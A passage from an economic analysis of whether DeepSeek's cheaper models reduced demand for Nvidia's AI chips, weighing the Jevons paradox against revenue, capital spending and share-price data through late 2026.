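The lowest figure comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which measured the trend since 2016 and was available when Bernstein wrote its note. The other two are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Computing grows faster than cost because each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as it did a year earlier. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's database, shows the cost of the most expensive training run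 rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. By that measure, the growth that Bernstein assigned to one year took more than three years.

So Bernstein's arithmetic understated the risk. A tenfold saving could hold down training budgets for two or three years rather than one, which is long enough to hurt a company valued on rapid growth.

The conclusion may still be right, for a reason that Bernstein did not give. Training costs rose 2.4-fold a year while algorithms were also improving, by a factor of about four a year if Dario Amodei's guess is right. The labs could have used those gains to train equally good models for less money, but they trained better models and spent more. If V3's saving was an ordinary step in the same process, as Amodei believed, the past growth in costs already includes savings like it, and there is nothing extra to offset. Only the part of the saving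 beyond that trend could have lowered budgets, and only if the labs stopped wanting better models.

### Had the labs' plans allowed for it?

Bernstein assumed that the top labs already knew DeepSeek's methods. If so, their companies already knew how much the methods saved when they set their budgets, and DeepSeek gave them no new reason to cut spending.

This can't be wholly right for one of Nvidia's largest customers. According to Blockworks, Mark Zuckerberg immediately set up four "war rooms" of Meta engineers to catch up with DeepSeek's efficiency. Meta was evidently surprised, yet it reaffirmed its plans to spend tens of billions of dollars that year, as did Microsoft. Perhaps learning more efficient methods does not make a lab want fewer chips, but that is a different argument from Bernstein's.

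The argument also covers only what engineers knew. Even a lab that had used all of DeepSeek's methods for a year had not yet faced competition from a free model as good as o1. If such models push prices down far enough, labs may lack the revenue to pay for the chips they planned to buy, even if their technical forecasts were right.

### When cheaper AI does not mean more chips

Blockworks pointed out that the paradox applies only where cost limits use, and that nobody yet knew whether this was true of AI. Demirer and colleagues later found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with equal test scores, yet the open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic had dropped to about 25% by December 2025. This gives reason to doubt that cost is what limits use, since many customers were evidently choosing models for reasons other than price and test scores.

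Hill (2026) adds further conditions in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, which discusses AI that checks and scores work. He expects use to grow only where people have a lot of unmet demand and other costs, such as preparing the evidence, reviewing the output and correcting mistakes, do not dominate. Suppose computing is half the cost of a task and staff time is the other half. Making the computing ten times cheaper lowers the total cost by only 45%. Even if demand has an elasticity of 1.5 with respect to total cost, people would do the task about 2.5 times as often, and the chips needed for it would fall by three-quarters.

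Demand for computing can also level off. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, note that data centers did 550% more computation in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6% more electricity. Efficiency kept pace with demand because growth in each new use, such as video streaming, eventually slowed as people had enough of it. Wiesner and colleagues think reasoning models are different, since more computing keeps improving the answers and so any saving goes into longer reasoning. They worry about energy use and have no stake in Nvidia's sales, so their argument is useful support for Rasgon's view. But their phrase "virtually unbounded demand" refers to how much computing models can use, and demand for chips also depends on whether customers find the better answers worth paying for.

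More computing need not mean more Nvidia chips, either. Three days after the selloff, the market research firm TrendForce predicted in *Rising AI Infrastructure Demand Highlights Industry Shift Toward Cost-Effective Solutions* (2025) that buyers would examine AI investments more strictly and use efficient software to rely less on GPUs. It also expected cloud companies to use more chips of their own design. Kahn noted that Nvidia had less of an edge in inference than in training, but could lose market share and still grow. If total demand rose 3.2-fold while Nvidia's share halved, for example, its sales would still rise by 60%. With an elasticity of 1, total demand would stay the same and its sales would halve. In TMTPost's *Nvidia CEO Calls Concern over DeepSeek R1 "Completely Wrong"*, Huang answered that many custom chips never reach a data center, and that big customers want chips that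 earn them more revenue rather than cheaper ones.

Most of the people who cited Jevons that week stood to gain if others believed them. Nadella's company sells computing, and Cantor Fitzgerald was telling clients to buy Nvidia on any weakness. Rasgon still rated Nvidia Outperform in March, with a price target of $185, nearly 70% above the share price. *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* called Nadella's logic self-serving but said it had "a ring of truth", which seems fair. Raymond James, by contrast, thought DeepSeek's progress was bad news for large GPU clusters.

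Morningstar, a research firm, was more guarded than Bernstein. Colello (2025), in *Nvidia*, doubted that the big buyers would pause their plans but called it "a risk that certainly bears watching". He kept his estimate of the shares' fair value at $130, close to the price after the fall. He expected demand to hold up mainly because AI companies still wanted more GPUs than they could get. This reasoning holds even if demand is not elastic, because during a shortage other customers buy the chips that one customer no longer needs. Nvidia's sales therefore don't fall until the shortage ends.

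## What happened to chip demand afterward?

Companies kept buying more AI chips after the selloff. Nvidia's data center revenue, which comes mostly from AI chips and the equipment that connects them, tripled over the next seven quarters.

| Quarter ended | Nvidia's data center revenue | Compared with January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $35.6 billion | |
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 1.4 times |
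| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | 2.5 times |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 3.0 times |

Growth also sped up. Nvidia (2025) reported that data center revenue in the October 2025 quarter was 66% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia (2026) reported a 117% rise for the July 2026 quarter. Nvidia also reported a 110% rise for the October 2026 quarter.

Nvidia forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, up from $115.8 billion in the October quarter. The January quarter has an extra week, and the forecast assumes no sales of data center computing to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s $130 Billion Forecast Lifts U.S. Futures and Asian Stocks* (2026). Revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, after total revenue grew 20% in the October quarter. The forecast may be cautious, though. Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter was almost $7 billion above the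 $109 billion that analysts had expected (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

### Computing power and capital expenditure

Revenue can grow just because prices rise, so quantities matter too. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Nvidia's data center revenue grew about 1.9-fold a year over the period in the table. The two figures cover different sets of companies, but together they suggest that buyers were getting more computing power per dollar.

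In November Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown faster still, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. The estimate counts all chips sold to date. Epoch AI attributed the growth largely to newer chips and expected it to slow.

In January 2025, investors feared that the hyperscalers would trim their budgets. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had spent about $230 billion on capital expenditure in 2024, according to CNBC. A month after the selloff, they planned to invest up to $320 billion in 2025, according to *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings* (McKenna, 2025). In January 2026, analysts expected about $475 billion for that year, Insurance Journal reported.

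The January estimate now looks low. It is 48% above the plans for 2025, whereas Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled from a year earlier in both the July and October quarters of 2026. Other customers may account for part of the difference.

### The first weeks after the selloff

Prices for existing GPUs can react to demand within days, long before anyone builds a new data center. On 31 January 2025, four days after the selloff, Patel and colleagues described H100 prices as "soaring". They wrote that DeepSeek's models had already increased demand enough to affect the prices of H100s and H200s, a version with more memory. They thought people were exaggerating the Jevons paradox, but that it was closer to the truth than the fear of a glut.

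The effect on the H200 is plausible. R1 stores most of its 671 billion parameters at one byte each, or about 671 gigabytes in total. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and one with eight H200s has 1,128. A company that wanted to run R1 on its own machines therefore needed H200s or a second H100 server.

This is the most direct evidence that DeepSeek itself raised the demand for chips. But R1 was new and free as well as cheap to run, and a free model as good as o1 would have attracted users even if it had been no more efficient than its rivals. A few days of high prices are also weak evidence about demand in the following years.

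In February 2025, Nvidia reported record revenue of $130.5 billion for the fiscal year, including $11 billion in the last quarter from Blackwell, its new generation of chips. That quarter ended on 26 January, the day before the selloff, so DeepSeek could hardly have affected the results, though McKenna took them as a sign that it had not hurt sales. The hyperscalers' spending plans were better evidence of DeepSeek's effect on demand, because their chief executives set them out on earnings calls when they already knew about R1.

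### Did cheaper AI cause the growth?

The forecast that DeepSeek would lead companies to spend less on chips was wrong. Edison Lee of Jefferies had said demand for computing might drop from 2026, but Nvidia's data center revenue doubled in the year to October 2026.

Rasgon's claim that users would absorb the savings is much harder to test, because nobody knows how many chips companies would have bought if DeepSeek had never released its models. Before the selloff, Meta had already increased its spending budget, and the companies behind Stargate had already announced the data center project. Since then, labs have competed to train better models, reasoning models and agents have used more computing per task, and investors have been willing to finance new data centers. Each of these would have raised chip sales even without efficiency gains.

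Epoch AI's estimates don't show an obvious effect either. Computing power sold per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 onward. If V3 and R1 had greatly increased demand, one might expect growth to have picked up in 2025.

But the sales figures could miss a real Jevons effect, at least for a while, if chips are in short supply. Jensen Huang said in Nvidia's November 2025 results that "cloud GPUs are sold out". In a shortage, sales depend on how many chips the industry can make, so extra demand leads to longer waits and higher prices before it leads to more sales.

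Retrospectives published a year after the selloff mostly gave a different reason than Rasgon had for why chip demand held up. Insurance Journal wrote that the idea of much cheaper AI had so far been "largely a mirage", and that investors relaxed as reports showed DeepSeek to be less of a competitive threat than they had feared. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the selloff a "massive overreaction". On this account, demand held up because the shock was small, whereas Rasgon had argued that it would hold up even if the savings were real.

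The price of AI at a given level of performance has fallen steeply, so "mirage" goes too far. Hardware has also become more efficient. Nvidia said Blackwell delivered ten times the throughput per megawatt of its previous generation, and the company's sales kept rising as customers adopted it. A large gain in efficiency can therefore at least coincide with rising demand for chips.

To isolate the effect, a researcher would need a case where a model's price fell while its quality stayed the same. They would then have to count tokens across the whole market, including those sold by rivals, and work out how many chips it took to produce them. The work by Demirer and colleagues and OpenRouter's data on OpenAI's discounts come closest, but both largely reflect customers switching sellers, and neither links token use to chip purchases.

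More recent figures have the same weakness. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and that the delivery company DoorDash was moving simpler work to a Chinese model because it was cheaper and performed better. Customers evidently respond to price. But if DoorDash runs the same tasks on a model that needs less computing, its demand for chips falls.

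### Overbuilding and circular deals

Rising chip sales are also a poor measure of user demand if the buyers are building too much. Insurance Journal reported that by January 2026, investors were worried about overbuilding and doubted that OpenAI could spend the more than $1 trillion it had committed to AI infrastructure. They were also wary of circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then uses the money to buy the supplier's products. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) notes that Nvidia has invested in many companies that buy its chips.

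Nvidia's accounts for the October 2025 quarter show that it spent $3.7 billion on stakes with no public market, mostly in private companies, up from $0.5 billion a year earlier. Even if the recipients had spent all of it on Nvidia's chips, that would have been 7% of the quarter's data center revenue and less than a fifth of the increase from a year earlier. Customers' unpaid bills came to about 59% of quarterly revenue, the same share as in January 2025, so Nvidia had not begun to give them noticeably longer to pay.

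Such circular deals were therefore too small to explain most of the growth up to then. They may have mattered more in 2026, and they can take other forms, such as loans or guarantees. An AI company can also buy chips with money from ordinary investors and still fail to earn it back. Chip sales would then rise for several years before falling, which was still possible given the figures so far.

### Share prices and later Chinese models

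A year after the selloff, Nvidia's shares were up 58%, roughly matching its sales growth, but its share price and sales have often diverged since. At the end of July 2026, the semiconductor index was 23% below its 22 June record (Fortune, 2026), although Nvidia had just finished a quarter in which its data center revenue more than doubled. The memory chip maker SK Hynix announced a sixfold rise in quarterly profit that week, and its shares fell 19%, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026).

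Nvidia's shares moved even more in November, for reasons unrelated to demand. Huang resigned over a personal scandal with national security implications, and by 17 November, when Nvidia announced its October quarter results, the shares had lost more than 36% in a month. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and *Nvidia Stock Surges Over 32% on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement as CEO* (Manfredi, 2026) reported that the shares rose more than 32% that morning. Huang and Nvidia still faced congressional investigations, including one into the suspected diversion of advanced chips to China.

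Chip shares also fell after the release of another Chinese model, though much less than in January 2025. DeepSeek released V4, the successor to V3, in April 2026. V4 was extremely cheap and could run on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, but Gordon writes that it shocked the markets less than its predecessor.

Investors reacted more strongly to Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. K3 performed close to Anthropic's Fable 5, perhaps the best public model at the time. The next day TSMC's shares fell 7%, despite a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and Nvidia's were down 1.2% by early afternoon in New York. The Nasdaq Composite closed 1.4% lower, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

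K3 was only part of the reason, because a selloff in chip shares was already under way. Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* attributed that Friday's losses to doubts about AI valuations and to rising oil prices. Of the companies Gordon mentions, Moonshot's Chinese competitor Z.ai fell the most, losing almost 30%.

The prices of the two models suggest that investors were no longer worried mainly about efficiency. In July DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4, while Moonshot charged $15 for K3 and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5. If investors had feared that cheap models need fewer chips, V4 should have done more damage than K3. K3 surprised people because it showed how close a Chinese lab had come to the American leaders. That casts doubt on whether American companies can earn back what they spend on computing, and if they can't,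 Nvidia would eventually be hurt too.

Liu (2026) reported in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that analysts still expected demand for computing to keep rising after Moonshot's K3. Moonshot wanted more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its next model, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*. But the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made chips, so the growth in Chinese demand need not go to Nvidia.

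### What Rasgon said later

Rasgon remained optimistic about demand, but his reasons changed. In November 2025 he saw no credible sign of a slowdown and rejected comparisons with the crash of 2001, according to TBPN Digest's *Bernstein semiconductor analyst Stacy Rasgon* (2025). Huang had just disclosed $500 billion of orders for Nvidia's two newest generations of chips across 2025 and 2026. Customers had ordered about 20 million chips and so far received 6 million. Orders are better evidence of the next year's demand than the Jevons paradox, and Nvidia's data center revenue did double over that year. Rasgon acknowledged that only the first parts of very large commitments, such as OpenAI's, were probably firm.

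By May 2026 Rasgon was pointing to demand from AI agents. "There's no such thing as too many chips," he said in a radio interview quoted by Ehsan (2026) in *Bernstein Analyst*. He was dismissing the question of which chip company was gaining market share, because he thought the industry needed more chips. Taken literally, the remark goes well beyond the Bernstein note, which said only that users would probably absorb any freed capacity. It also fits poorly with his earlier caution about OpenAI's orders.

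On 9 November 2026, Rasgon still rated Nvidia Outperform with a price target of $400, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX's *BERNSTEIN RESEARCH stuft NVIDIA CORP auf 'Outperform'* (2026). He lowered the rating to Market-Perform, Bernstein's middle grade, after Huang resigned. *Nvidia Aktie* (2026) reports that Bernstein reversed the downgrade eleven days later, when Huang returned. The target stayed at $200, half what it had been two weeks earlier, according to a second dpa-AFX notice.

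Rasgon downgraded Nvidia because of the loss of Huang and the government investigations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon Downgrades Nvidia After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026). He also thought Nvidia's competitors were winning real business. Broadcom expected its data center revenue to reach $115 billion in 2027 and double to $230 billion in 2028, so Rasgon's doubts about Nvidia did not extend to demand for AI chips.
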